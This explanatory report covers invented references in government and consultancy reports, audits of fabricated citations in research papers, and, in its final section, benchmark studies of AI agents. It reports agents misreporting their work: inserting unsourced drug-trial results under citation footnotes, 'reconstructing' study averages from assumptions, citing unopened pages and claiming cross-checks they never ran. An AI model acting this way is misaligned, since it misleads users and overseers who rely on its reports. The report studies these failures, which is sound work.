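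One of the invented references is to a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*, supposedly by the National Film Board. Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025) traces it to a University of Victoria style guide, which uses the made-up film to show students how to format a citation. A language model could have learned the example from the web and reproduced it. A person could also have copied it as a template and forgotten to replace it, as some authors did with the "phantom reference" of 2017. The citation shows that nobody checked the entry, but on its own it is weak evidence of AI use.

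Bernard Davis, the education minister at the time, denied that AI had played any part. He called it "preposterous" that someone would ask a machine for an entire accord with 450 citations, according to the local radio station VOCM (2025). But one person using a chatbot to finish the bibliography could have produced the 15 false references.

The government changed its position after an election brought another party to power. In November the education department called the "inaccurate citations and references generated by AI" unacceptable, according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*. The department did not identify who had used AI. Goodnough and Burke had told the CBC that they didn't know where the errors arose and could "only assume that it happened with government". The new ministers had little reason to protect their predecessors,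 which helps explain the admission but doesn't necessarily make it less true. The province took the accord off its website and hired a research and editing firm, Brack and Brine, to check every reference.

### Cases in the United States, Europe and South Africa

In May 2025 a commission of senior US officials, including the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the MAHA ("Make America Healthy Again") report on chronic disease in children. NOTUS reporters found that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist, according to their article in Undark, *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025). One was a study of anxiety in adolescents attributed to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who was surprised to hear of it. Others concerned drug advertising and the overprescribing of asthma medicines to children, according to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic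 disease in US kids includes fake citations, other errors*.

The best evidence of AI use is the string "oaicite" in some of the report's web addresses. PolitiFact's *MAHA report AI fake citations* explains that ChatGPT users have seen the same string in the chatbot's output. Bill Marler's *MAHA and AI* reproduces a passage in which the *Washington Post* called it a definitive sign that AI had collected the research. The string shows that somebody copied those addresses from ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT wrote any of the report's text or invented the seven studies, which may have had no such marker.

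The White House spoke of "formatting issues" and began replacing the false references within hours. It noted each change in the report at first, but stopped while the *New York Times* was finding two more nonexistent papers and the *Washington Post* 21 dead links, according to The BMJ's *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report*. Officials also deleted the "oaicite" strings, which were the clearest trace of how they had compiled the references. PolitiFact judged that the replacement sources did support the findings, some of which the White House had also reworded. But The BMJ reported new errors, and complaints from scientists whose real papers the commission had cited for conclusions the papers don't support.

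Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, examined two reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had published in October and November 2025, and found that many of the links failed. According to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which summarises an investigation by *Der Spiegel*, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were wrong. One dead link looks invented rather than outdated. It supposedly led to a Microsoft page about a group of Russian hackers and had "APT29" in the address, but Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. A model guessing the address would probably use APT29 because it is the more common name.

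ENISA admitted "deficiencies", blamed human error and said it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions". Even minor revisions could account for the invented web pages, because a model that tidies a list of footnotes has to write out every address again and can change one in the process. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, said that a single click would have exposed the problem, which is true at least of the dead links.

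South Africa's case attracted attention partly because the document was a draft national policy on AI. The communications department published it on 10 April 2026, and the news site News24 then found that several of the academic journals it cited were fictitious. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious. The department initially maintained that the discrepancies did not affect the policy's substance, according to African Insider. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, which was 16 days into a two-month public comment period, going by the dates in Fasken (2026). Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reported that Malatsi called AI-generated citations the "most plausible explanation". This is an inference from the references themselves and does not establish who used which tool.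 A notice in the Government Gazette of 12 June made the withdrawal official, according to ITWeb (2026).

| Document | False references found | Evidence of AI use | Issuer's explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Human Resources Plan, Newfoundland and Labrador | At least 4 | Deloitte's admission | AI helped with a few citations | Deloitte promised to check and correct the citations |
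| Education Accord, Newfoundland and Labrador | At least 15 of about 450 | The later government's admission | First a denial, then AI | Province took it offline and hired a firm to check it |
| MAHA report, United States | 9 nonexistent works; 522 footnotes in total | "oaicite" in web addresses | Formatting errors | White House replaced references, later without noting the changes |
| Two threat reports, ENISA | 26 of 492 footnotes wrong in one report | A false address, and the agency's admission of AI editing | Human error and minor AI edits | Agency accepted responsibility |
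| Draft AI policy, South Africa | At least 10% of academic references | The minister's inference | AI-generated citations | Minister withdrew the whole draft |

These counts are not directly comparable. ENISA's 26 are incorrect footnotes, some of which may cite real documents but give the wrong address, while the nine American cases are works that nobody could find. Most of the counts are also minimums, because a journalist who has found several false references can publish without checking the remaining hundreds.

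Nobody can calculate from these cases what share of government reports contain invented references. Reporters and academics noticed these documents because something in them looked odd, and nobody has counted the reports in which they found no problems. Researchers have made such counts for academic papers.

### The audit of biomedical papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the largest count of invented references in medical papers as a letter in *The Lancet* on 7 May 2026. They examined about 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, taken from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. The papers contain 125.6 million references.

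The method relies on the identification number that PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, gives each article. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the software retrieved the article for each reference that had a number and compared its details with those in the reference. If they differed too much, filters removed harmless discrepancies, such as abbreviated titles. The software then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team recorded an ordinary error if the software found the work under another number, and counted the reference as fabricated if it found nothing in any of the four.

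Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the rate was one in 458, and in early 2026 (up to the seventh week) it reached one in 277. News reports also mention a twelvefold increase between 2023 and the end of 2025, from 4 to 51.3 per 10,000 papers. Those figures must count fabricated references rather than papers containing them, since even one paper in 277 is only 36 per 10,000.

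The system's precision was 91%, meaning that about nine in every hundred references it labelled as fabricated were not. Applied to the total, that is roughly 360 false alarms, far too few to explain the increase. Missed fabrications are a bigger problem. The team did not estimate their number, as Practical Neurology notes, and it left out the 23% of references that have no PubMed number, according to HealthDay (2026). An invented article has no PubMed number of its own, so the audit could include it only if the reference carried another article's number or one that matched no article. Many fabrications were therefore probably among the references that the team never checked.

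Most of the affected papers (2,564) had one or two fabricated references, but in one 2025 paper on a type of urinary surgery, 60% of the 30 checked references were fabricated. Each fabricated reference matched the paper's topic and listed real urologists as authors. Topaz told CBS News (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*) that nobody had corrected or retracted any of the errors his team identified.

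### The estimate of 146,932 references

Zhao and colleagues also examined about 2.5 million papers, but theirs came from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. The first three are preprint archives, where researchers post papers before or without peer review. From PubMed Central, they took a random tenth of recent papers. They searched for references by title, so they could check those without an identification number.

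The team first compared 111 million references with two databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found matches for 95.1%. They then used a language model to filter out references to non-academic works, such as news articles, extracted the remaining titles again and repeated the search. This left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they accepted any of these references that they found in Google Scholar or whose title several other papers had cited. This last rule is generous because it treats a false reference as real once enough people have copied it, as they have copied the nonexistent article attributed to Ben Williamson.

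The researchers count only the excess of unmatched titles over the rate before ChatGPT. By August 2025 that excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. This came to about 12,700 references for that month, nearly two thirds of them in PubMed Central. The total of 146,932 for 2025 is a projection, because the data end in August and the researchers assumed that the trends continued until December.

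This method has no precision figure comparable to the 91%, because it does not judge individual references. The estimate would be too high if authors began to cite more obscure or very recent works that the databases had not yet indexed. However, the researchers ignored real titles with invented authors, and they consider their figure a lower bound. These two effects bias the estimate in opposite directions, so no single error rate describes it.

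### Why the two counts differ

The two results for biomedical papers differ by a factor of about twenty. At the end of 2025, Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The papers in its audit averaged 39 references with PubMed numbers, so about one in 7,700 checked references was fabricated, or 0.013%. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central a few months earlier was 0.27%.

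Both rates could still be roughly right. They would agree if a little over 1% of the references that Topaz's team left out were fabricated, and invented works are much more likely than real ones to lack a number. But some of the gap could come from real works that Zhao and colleagues failed to match. For medicine, 0.013% is best read as a minimum and 0.27% as an estimate that depends on the baseline.

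Smaller studies show how much the count of invented references depends on checking by hand. Denny and colleagues could confirm only 30 of 464 suspicious references in computing education as hallucinated. These were spread across 14 papers, one of which contained seven. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five automatic checkers on 104 references, of which 71 were sound. The checkers wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71. A count based only on such a tool would consist largely of false alarms.

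Computer scientists have also audited their own conferences. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found hallucinated references in 20 papers (0.28%) at computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 275 papers (2.59%) in 2025. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a comparison of citation checkers, the company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 (1.1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. These percentages look high beside Zhao and colleagues' because they are shares of papers rather than references. Definitions also differ. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, count real works cited with a substantially wrong list of authors, which a search by title alone would accept.

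### How common the problem is

The increase in invented references is well supported. Topaz's team checked references using identification numbers, Zhao and colleagues used titles, and both found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024. Denny and colleagues checked by hand and confirmed 3 hallucinated references in one computing education conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

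The timing is harder to explain. Topaz's team points out that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a paper, so articles written with the first popular chatbots would have appeared from about mid-2024. This delay cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues also found a late rise in preprints, which appear without it. They suggest that newer tools that search the web and compile citations automatically may be the cause. If so, web search has not prevented invented references and may have encouraged authors to hand over more of the work. But they have no data on which tools the authors used, so this remains a conjecture.

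The same gap limits conclusions about AI in general. Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in fields and papers whose wording suggests heavy use of language models, which makes the models a likely major cause. Topaz's team also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. In one surgical journal, 11 papers by the same two authors contained 15 fabricated references in total. A paper mill could have invented references with or without a chatbot.

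In the experiments from 2023 to 2025 that Zhao and colleagues cite, between 19.9% and 91.4% of model-generated references were false in some way. Published papers have far lower rates because authors find most of their references without a model and remove some of the invented ones. Most of the increase came from papers with a small proportion of unmatched references, so the low rates do not mean that only a few careless people are responsible. Papers in which at least half of the references had no match remained rare. On SSRN, the share of papers with up to 10% unmatched references rose by more than 7 percentage points, and the share with 50% or more rose by 2.

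Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing references they could not match in databases, and found that 85.3% of those references remained in the published journal versions. Some will have been real works missing from the databases, so reviewers would have had no reason to delete them.

Zhao and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in government reports, legal filings and company documents, which have no comparable catalogues or editorial review. The cases from Newfoundland to South Africa make this plausible, but they don't show how common the problem is. Measuring that would require checking every reference in a random sample of government and consultancy reports.

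## Marketing reports by EY, KPMG, PwC and Accenture

Consultancies also publish free reports, which they call "thought leadership", to attract clients. No client commissions these reports, so nobody outside the firm reviews a draft or can demand a refund. In 2026 the company GPTZero said it had found false references in reports by Accenture and three of its competitors, EY, KPMG and PwC, which together with Deloitte make up the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms. The problems also affect statistics and examples of what named companies and governments do with AI.

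### What GPTZero sells and how it checks

GPTZero described the EY, KPMG and PwC cases in a series of articles, *Chasing the Hallucinations*. The company sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, and it ended each article with an advertisement for its citation checker, so it has an interest in making the problem look large.

GPTZero has two tools. One searches the web and academic databases for each cited work, and the other estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. Fortune (2026) notes that critics often fault AI-text detectors for labelling human writing as AI. GPTZero's commercial interest matters less for the citation checks, because readers can search for a reportedly missing McKinsey report themselves, but they can't check a probability of AI authorship in the same way.

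GPTZero says its citation checker is more than 99% accurate. In its article on KPMG, the company explains that the tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations but also raises more false alarms, because it flags anything it can't find online. The 99% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a flagged reference is really false. For these investigations, staff also checked the tool's results by hand.

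GPTZero found the EY, KPMG and PwC reports with an automated search of consultancy publications. It has not said how many reports it scanned or how many had no problems, so nobody can calculate from these cases how common such problems are. The same is true of the government reports.

### EY Canada on loyalty schemes

In late 2025 EY Canada published *Points of Attack*, a 44-page report on fraud in loyalty-point and air-mile schemes. EY's consultants wrote it to market their cybersecurity business, according to The Indian Express. GPTZero found that 16 of the report's 27 citations were to nonexistent sources and that another four "may not exist online", as reported in Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services*.

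Some of these verdicts are better supported than others. GPTZero explains eight of them in its article, and the only evidence for four is a dead web address. One of these four concerns a supposed article on the news site BleepingComputer. GPTZero concedes that the article may have been removed, but doesn't mention checking a web archive. The definition of a false citation that it published with its later investigations excludes dead links. The verdict on a supposed publication by the research firm Gartner has better support, because GPTZero searched for the title as well as the address and found no match.

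The report uses its most prominent statistic, US$200 billion, for two different quantities. The executive summary gives it as the value of the global market for loyalty points, of which customers leave 30–50% unused, while page 10 gives it as the value of the unused points alone. They can't both be true, because at that rate $200 billion in unused points would imply a total of at least $400 billion.

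EY cited a different false source for each version. The first version's source is a Forbes article by Blake Morgan, "The $200 Billion Loyalty Economy". The link is broken, and none of Morgan's Forbes articles has that title. The second version's source is McKinsey's "Loyalty Economics Report (2022)", which doesn't exist. Its link goes to McKinsey's home page.

The McKinsey reference had appeared six months before EY's report, in a blog post published by the British online magazine Financial IT. The post says that more than $200 billion in points "sit idle each year" and lists the same nonexistent McKinsey report among its sources. GPTZero concludes that the reference passed from the blog to EY. A chatbot could also have invented the same reference for both writers, but EY's sentence is so similar to the blog's that copying is more likely. The $200 billion figure may have a real origin, since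 a different Forbes article, from 2020, uses the phrase "$200 billion loyalty economy".

Two other figures are real but badly sourced. On page 6, EY wrote that 72% of loyalty programmes had reported theft or fraud, and credited a 2019 post by the payment company Paystone. On page 11, it credited the same figure to the fraud-prevention company Forter. Both companies give the figure, but it seems to come from a 2017 survey by the polling firm Ipsos.

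The report also says on page 6 that fraud attacks had increased by 89% since 2019. Page 11 gives the same 89% as the increase from 2018 to 2019, which Forter's index partly confirms. A client who read only page 6 would think that attacks had almost doubled since 2019, although that increase had already happened by 2019.

EY removed the report from its website and said it was "reviewing the circumstances that led to this article's publication". It added that the study was not connected to any client project. Information Age, The Indian Express and Raconteur all credit the findings to GPTZero rather than to their own checks.

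### KPMG on AI agents

In October 2025, KPMG International published *Total Experience*, a report on customer service and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision). The report describes how companies in different countries use AI and cites sources for these case studies in 45 footnotes.

GPTZero judged only five of the 45 citations accurate. For another 28, it found a probable source whose title, author or date differed from the citation, so these references are altered rather than fabricated. For example, KPMG cites "Transforming Operations via Agentic AI" in the magazine Computer Weekly, where the real headline is "ING Bank transforming operations through agentic AI". Anyone who searched for the cited title would soon find the real article. The remaining 12 citations were too vague to match with any source.

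GPTZero also compared the 33 sources it could identify with the claims they were meant to support. Its two sets of verdicts can be combined:

| Verdict on the reference | Source supports the claim | Source supports part of it | Source does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

In the KPMG report, only one of the five accurate references fully supports its claim, compared with six of the 16 "hallucinations". The numbers are small and some of the labels are debatable. GPTZero gave one source only partial credit because of its poor quality, and failed another because the footnote seemed to be two paragraphs late. Still, the correctly formatted references were no more likely than the others to support the report's claims.

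Most of the unsupported claims concern AI agents. KPMG wrote that the East Japan Railway Company uses agents to recommend journeys and predict disruptions. The source seems to be a 2019 press release about the company joining a transport alliance, which doesn't mention AI. The source for the claim about the Dutch telecoms company KPN describes human agents.

GPTZero suspects that somebody asked an AI research tool for examples of agentic AI in each country, and that the tool supplied them whether or not the companies used agentic AI. This fits the errors well, but a consultant determined to find examples could have exaggerated in the same way. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system used and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

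Others have checked GPTZero's findings on the case studies more directly than its other findings. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* reports that the Financial Times verified the errors and that UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what KPMG had written about them. An organisation's own account of how it uses AI is better evidence than a press release. GPTZero had marked all four case studies as unsupported by their sources.

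One of the report's statistics is harder to judge. KPMG wrote that 55% of chief executives rank AI "as their top investment priority" and cited only "KPMG research". The obvious source is KPMG's own survey of chief executives, published the same month, but it gives 71%, and the previous year's survey gives 64%. GPTZero accepts that there may be an innocent explanation. The 71% are executives who call AI "a top investment priority", and fewer would presumably rank it first, so KPMG may have been referring to a different survey question. Readers can't check this from the footnote.

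KPMG removed the report from its websites, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS's *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen*.

### Four reports by PwC Middle East

GPTZero next examined four reports that PwC's Middle East firm published between 2024 and 2026. They cover government services, electric and self-driving vehicles, the cybersecurity of vehicle charging, and agentic AI. The Financial Times verified GPTZero's findings in an article that The Irish Times reprinted.

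Only four references in the reports meet GPTZero's definition of a false citation. The clearest example is "The impact of electric vehicle adoption on urban air quality in Riyadh", supposedly published in the *Journal of Transport & Health* in 2024. PwC's reference gives three authors, a volume, an issue, page numbers and a DOI, but neither the journal nor the named authors seem to have published such a study. Another reference partly matches a real article but has the wrong authors and date, so it is better described as altered.

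More often, PwC cited real documents for things they don't contain. Its report on electric vehicles gives a figure of 13 million charging points in China and cites the *Global EV Outlook 2025* of the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's figure is 3.58 million public charging points in 2024. GPTZero thinks an AI tool confused charging points with electric cars, because the IEA's data also contain a figure of 13 million cars. But the figure for cars is from the 2026 edition, not the one PwC cited. PwC's figure might instead include private chargers, in which case the number would be roughly right but the source wrong.

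The familiar claim that human error causes 90% of traffic accidents appears three times in one report. The first mention has a footnote, the second has none, and the third has two, each to a different source. The GPTZero researcher Paul Esau told the Financial Times that the claim "isn't fake", but that no human would cite one fact in this way. This is too confident, since several people writing separate passages could easily do so. But the repetition does suggest that nobody checked the footnotes across the finished report.

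The report on charging contains better evidence of AI use. The web address it gives for one news article ends in "utm_source=chatgpt.com". Websites use such tags to record where a visitor came from, so somebody almost certainly copied the address from ChatGPT. As with the MAHA report, that doesn't mean the chatbot wrote the surrounding text.

PwC's examples of successful AI projects are also unreliable. PwC illustrated agentic AI with a "real world success story" about how the bank JPMorgan automated the review of loan agreements. Its source was a teenage blogger with 280 followers. The project was real, but journalists had first reported on it in 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared.

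The report on government services promotes Citizen Pulse, a PwC product that supposedly analyses public feedback in real time. PwC claims that government bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia use it. The footnotes lead to three government websites and a press release by the software company Qualtrics, none of which mentions Citizen Pulse.

GPTZero concludes that PwC appears to have "hallucinated" both the product and its customers. The claim about the customers is plausible but less certain than the KPMG findings, because it rests on a lack of public evidence rather than on denials from the governments. The claim about the product depends on what PwC meant by the name. GPTZero itself found signs that PwC Australia ran surveys called Citizen Pulse between 2018 and 2023, so the authors, or their software, may have described an old survey as a more advanced product.

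PwC Middle East said it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations" and that it had quality controls it expected its staff to follow. It didn't explain how the errors got into the reports. New citations might fix the reference for the 90% claim, but a case study would still be wrong if the government it describes doesn't use the product.

### Accenture on African farming

Accenture's African business and researchers at IE University in Madrid wrote *Leapfrogging Development*, a report on how AI could help African agriculture. GPTZero examined it about a year after it went online. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) refers in its headline to "as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies". According to Dagens PS, GPTZero judged 15 of the report's 89 references to be invented or pieced together from several real ones, and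 also judged nine factual claims to be wrong or unsupported.

Three of the rejected references lead to the home pages of organisations, including the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, instead of the documents they name. Another cites the *East African Journal of Digital Development*, which has no entries in Crossref or OpenAlex. Small journals are sometimes missing from both, so its absence makes the journal doubtful but doesn't prove it never existed.

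The report also misquotes a ranking. It places Ghana 47th and Uganda 74th in a 2023 index of how prepared governments are for AI, by the consultancy Oxford Insights, but the index ranks Ghana 141st and Uganda 132nd. The false figures make both countries look far better prepared and reverse their order. The error matters because the report is about where AI could help, and a quick check of the index would have caught it.

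GPTZero examined two further papers by Accenture researchers, which the company had not officially published. Across all three, it rejected 31 of 245 references.

Accenture promised to correct and republish the report, but it blamed human error and said there was no evidence that AI hallucinations were responsible. GPTZero acknowledges that its analysis doesn't prove AI wrote the text. A person can misread a ranking or link to a home page by mistake, but it is harder to see how someone would accidentally cite a nonexistent journal, and Accenture's statement doesn't address this. When Dagens PS looked, the original report was still on the company's website, with Ghana in 47th place.

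### The scores for AI-written text

GPTZero also used its other tool to argue that AI had written some of these reports. According to Raconteur, it put the chance that EY's entire text was AI-generated at 72%. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* records that a communications firm promoted the finding to journalists in an email with the subject line "EY report was 72% AI-generated". The subject line misstated the probability as a share of the text.

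The scores can also change depending on which text is tested. The estimated chance that AI wrote all of PwC's report on government services was 84%, but it rose to 100% when GPTZero left out the references and other material at the end. Excluding reference lists may be reasonable because they are an unusual kind of writing. But the 100% is only the software's estimate, and nobody outside PwC knows whether AI wrote the whole report.

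GPTZero sees it as support for its scores that the PwC reports with suspicious references also tended to have high AI scores and unsupported claims. The Decoder repeats this point but also asks whether the false claims are really an AI problem. The correlation is weak evidence because GPTZero selected these reports for their problems. According to the Financial Times, it chose four that had both heavy signs of AI writing and poor footnotes. Showing a real connection would require testing a larger set of consultancy reports, including some with good references.

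### How false figures spread

A figure carries more authority when it comes from a well-known consultancy than from an unknown blog. The firm's website also attracts many visitors, so its reports tend to rank highly in search results. A journalist may quote the report without checking its sources, and a search-augmented model can retrieve the same page and repeat the number without its context. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, calls errors that spread in this way "secondary hallucinations".

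The nonexistent McKinsey report is the clearest traced case. It appeared first in the Financial IT blog post and then in EY's publication, where it looked more credible because a Big Four firm had cited it. GPTZero found that a Canberra Times article, which more than 60 Australian newspapers also carried, referred to EY's report, but GPTZero doesn't say whether the article repeated the $200 billion figure or any other false claim.

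GPTZero reports that trade publications such as CX Dive and Mi3, as well as a major Czech newspaper, covered KPMG's report, and that its claims, including the 55% figure, reappeared in the coverage. The figure has no traceable source, though it may turn out to be genuine.

GPTZero also asked chatbots questions and published screenshots of the answers. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all cited EY's report when asked how long it takes on average to detect loyalty fraud. In similar tests, ChatGPT and Gemini repeated claims from KPMG's report, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity repeated false claims from PwC's report on vehicle charging. These tests show that chatbots can repeat such claims, but not how often they do so for ordinary users. Few other sources cover a question as narrow as the one about loyalty fraud, so EY's report was more likely to appear.

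These examples document the spread of the reports, but none shows that anyone made a bad decision because of a false figure. GPTZero says the public impact of EY's report is difficult to measure, and suggests that it may have circulated in client briefings, which outsiders can't see. EY and KPMG could take down their own pages, but not the articles that had already quoted the reports.

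## Agents that could not find the figure they were asked for

GPTZero had no record of how the consultancies wrote their marketing reports, so it could only guess how false claims got into them. Researchers who test agents save each trajectory, so they can look up what an agent had found, or failed to find, before it wrote a number down.

### A drug with no filings

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the work of junior investment bankers, such as building financial models and client presentations. In one task, the user wanted a table comparing several competing drugs, including eblasakimab from ASLAN Pharmaceuticals. The footnotes had to name the clinical trials and cite sources such as press releases or company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

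The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, tried to open a filing by ASLAN and got an error. It wrote that it still needed "a firmer source for eblasakimab" and was checking whether ASLAN appeared under its number as a foreign company, to avoid relying only on memory. It then followed a suggestion in the error message and requested a list of the available filings, but the list was empty.

The agent then wrote a program to generate the PowerPoint and typed specific clinical results for eblasakimab straight into the code. Lau and colleagues point out that it could have left the cells blank, noted that the data were unavailable or searched in another way. They add that a banker working under time pressure might not double-check a trial result for a lesser-known drug.

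Some of the values may be correct. The agent's remark about memory suggests that GPT-5.4 had learned something about the drug in training, and models often recall published results accurately. But nobody could tell from the slide whether it had recalled these values accurately, and newer results may have appeared since its training. Even a correctly remembered figure doesn't justify a footnote that is supposed to cite a document.

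The bankers who wrote the task probably meant it to be answerable, unlike researchers who test agents with deliberately unanswerable questions. At least four bankers worked on each task, and the reviewers had to confirm that the agent's files and tools were sufficient to complete it. The agent had no internet access, only the supplied files and tools for SEC filings, market data and company profiles. Either the reviewers didn't notice that the figures were missing or the figures were somewhere the agent didn't look, both of which happen in ordinary office work.

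GPT-5.4 handled missing documents differently when asked to compare a company's bonds with those of FedEx, Amazon and two other logistics firms. Four of its five requests for filings failed. The error message again included a suggestion to request a list, but the agent repeated the failed request four more times unchanged. It then built the sheet from the one document it had and declared the task complete. Lau and colleagues class this as giving up on retrieval rather than as fabrication. The result is still bad, but a banker could notice that most of the bond data are missing. An invented trial result is harder to notice because it looks like every other cell in the table.

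### Results "reconstructed" from unreadable tables

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Fei, Liu and colleagues gave agents research problems taken from published papers. Each agent received a summary of earlier work and an unresolved question, but not the paper's answer. It then had to plan and carry out a study, write a report and review it.

One agent, running on the model MiniMax-M3, attempted a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies into an overall estimate. It used a page-reading tool to look for the means, standard deviations and p-values in one of these studies. The tool replied that the numbers were in image-based tables it could not read, and added, "I cannot fabricate or estimate these numbers."

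The agent then supplied numbers itself. For a trial by Menten and colleagues that measured weight gain, it wrote in its code comments that it would "reconstruct" the averages by assuming that the control group had gained about 2,800 grams. It also noted a reported gain of about 3,110 grams over 42 days there. It filled in an average for each group from assumptions like these and fragments of the paper's text.

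The agent then calculated Hedges' g, a standard measure of effect size. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, corrected for small samples. The agent reported an effect of +0.29 (95% confidence interval -0.07 to +0.94) at a dose of 5% and -2.55 (p = 0.047) at 15%. A reader would conclude that the lower dose had no clear effect and the higher dose reduced weight gain.

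The p-value is just below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a slightly different assumption about the control group might have made the result non-significant. The tool also could not read the standard deviations that the calculation needs. The confidence interval allows for random variation between subjects but not for the possibility that someone made up the averages.

Fei and colleagues describe invented results as rare and note that the agent in this case used real published values for some groups and labelled the step a "reconstruction". They place the case on the border between inventing results and circular validation, in which a study tests its conclusion on data generated by assuming that conclusion. But they write that the main conclusion about dose still depended on manufactured data.

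The agent's label makes the step sound more respectable than it was, because the agent started from a number it had assumed. Researchers who combine studies sometimes have to work out a missing value, but they start from a measured number and explain the calculation. For instance, they may calculate a standard deviation from a published confidence interval.

### How often agents invent results

Lau and colleagues worked with 172 bankers to write 100 tasks, each of which took a human banker five hours on average. A grading agent checked the agents' files against about 150 pass-or-fail criteria per task, and matched human bankers' verdicts 88% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the nine models, at about 58 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest, at about 29. Bankers also rated a set of outputs from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and considered none ready to send without changes. OpenAI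 and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these scores describe agents in early 2026.

The researchers then sorted the failures in GPT-5.4's trajectories. Abandoned searches accounted for 18% and fabrication for 13%, which suggests that missing data played a part in almost a third of the failures. Most of the rest were faulty code and formulas (41%) or reasoning errors (27%). These are shares of failures, not of tasks, so they don't mean that 13% of the presentations contained invented figures.

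Fei and colleagues provide something closer to a rate per task. They ran eight agents on 100 tasks each. Six used Anthropic's Claude Code software with different models, one used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5-mini, and one used Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Another agent, based on Claude Opus 5, checked the 800 trajectories and the resulting files for 45 types of failure. It recorded 12,712 instances, about 16 per run.

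It found invented results, the category that includes the weight-gain study, in 3 of 100 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, 3 by Claude Sonnet 5 and 36 by Qwen3.7-Max. Invented citations and data of untraceable origin, a separate category, appeared in anywhere from 13 runs for GLM-5.2 to 61 for GPT-5-mini. "Rare" is therefore a fair description of invented results in the best systems, or in comparison with other failures, but probably not of those in Qwen3.7-Max's runs.

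The judge's mistakes add some uncertainty. In 50 runs that human experts had also labelled, about 85% of its labels were correct, and it found 81% of the failures the experts found. The researchers had used the same 50 runs to refine their definitions, so the judge may do worse on others. They don't report its accuracy for each type of failure. One or two of the 3 cases in 100 could be false alarms, but errors of this size are unlikely to explain the gap between 3 and 36.

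The judge, itself a Claude model, also had to name the model behind each run in its analysis. It could have been more lenient toward Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, though nothing in the results shows that it was.

MiniMax-M3 invented another source in a study of companies' sustainability ratings. The agent cited a page on Volkswagen's website as the "primary source" for six ratings of the company, but its logged actions include no attempt to open that page, only repeated failed attempts to open two similar addresses. The ratings could have come from search results or from the model's training. Volkswagen had the largest differences between ratings in the dataset, so the study's main comparison relied heavily on the company's ratings.

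Most failures in these runs were less blatant. In 60.5% of runs, the report contained claims that the judge could not trace to anything the agent had done. In 82.5%, the agent found a serious flaw when it reviewed its own work but delivered the report without fixing it. In the drug and weight-gain cases, a clear warning also came before the invented numbers. The stronger models invented much less evidence, but all eight systems made unsupported claims at nearly the same rate.

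### Figures that first appear in the report

Some reported figures appear nowhere in the agent's work. In one run, GPT-5-mini compared the energy use of small neural networks, including one from which it had removed half the connections. Its data file listed 1,191.4 picojoules both before and after the removal, but its report listed about 596 picojoules for the smaller network. GPT-5-mini had assumed that removing half the connections would halve the energy use, and no calculation in its code produced the lower figure.

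DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote in a historical study that it had cross-checked its findings against a catalogue of 30 passages from one text and 14 from another. Its code contains no such catalogue, only the model's own scores for about 20 features. An automated grader gave the study full marks without checking it against the code. This case supports Fei and colleagues' argument that graders should examine the files an agent leaves behind as well as its report.

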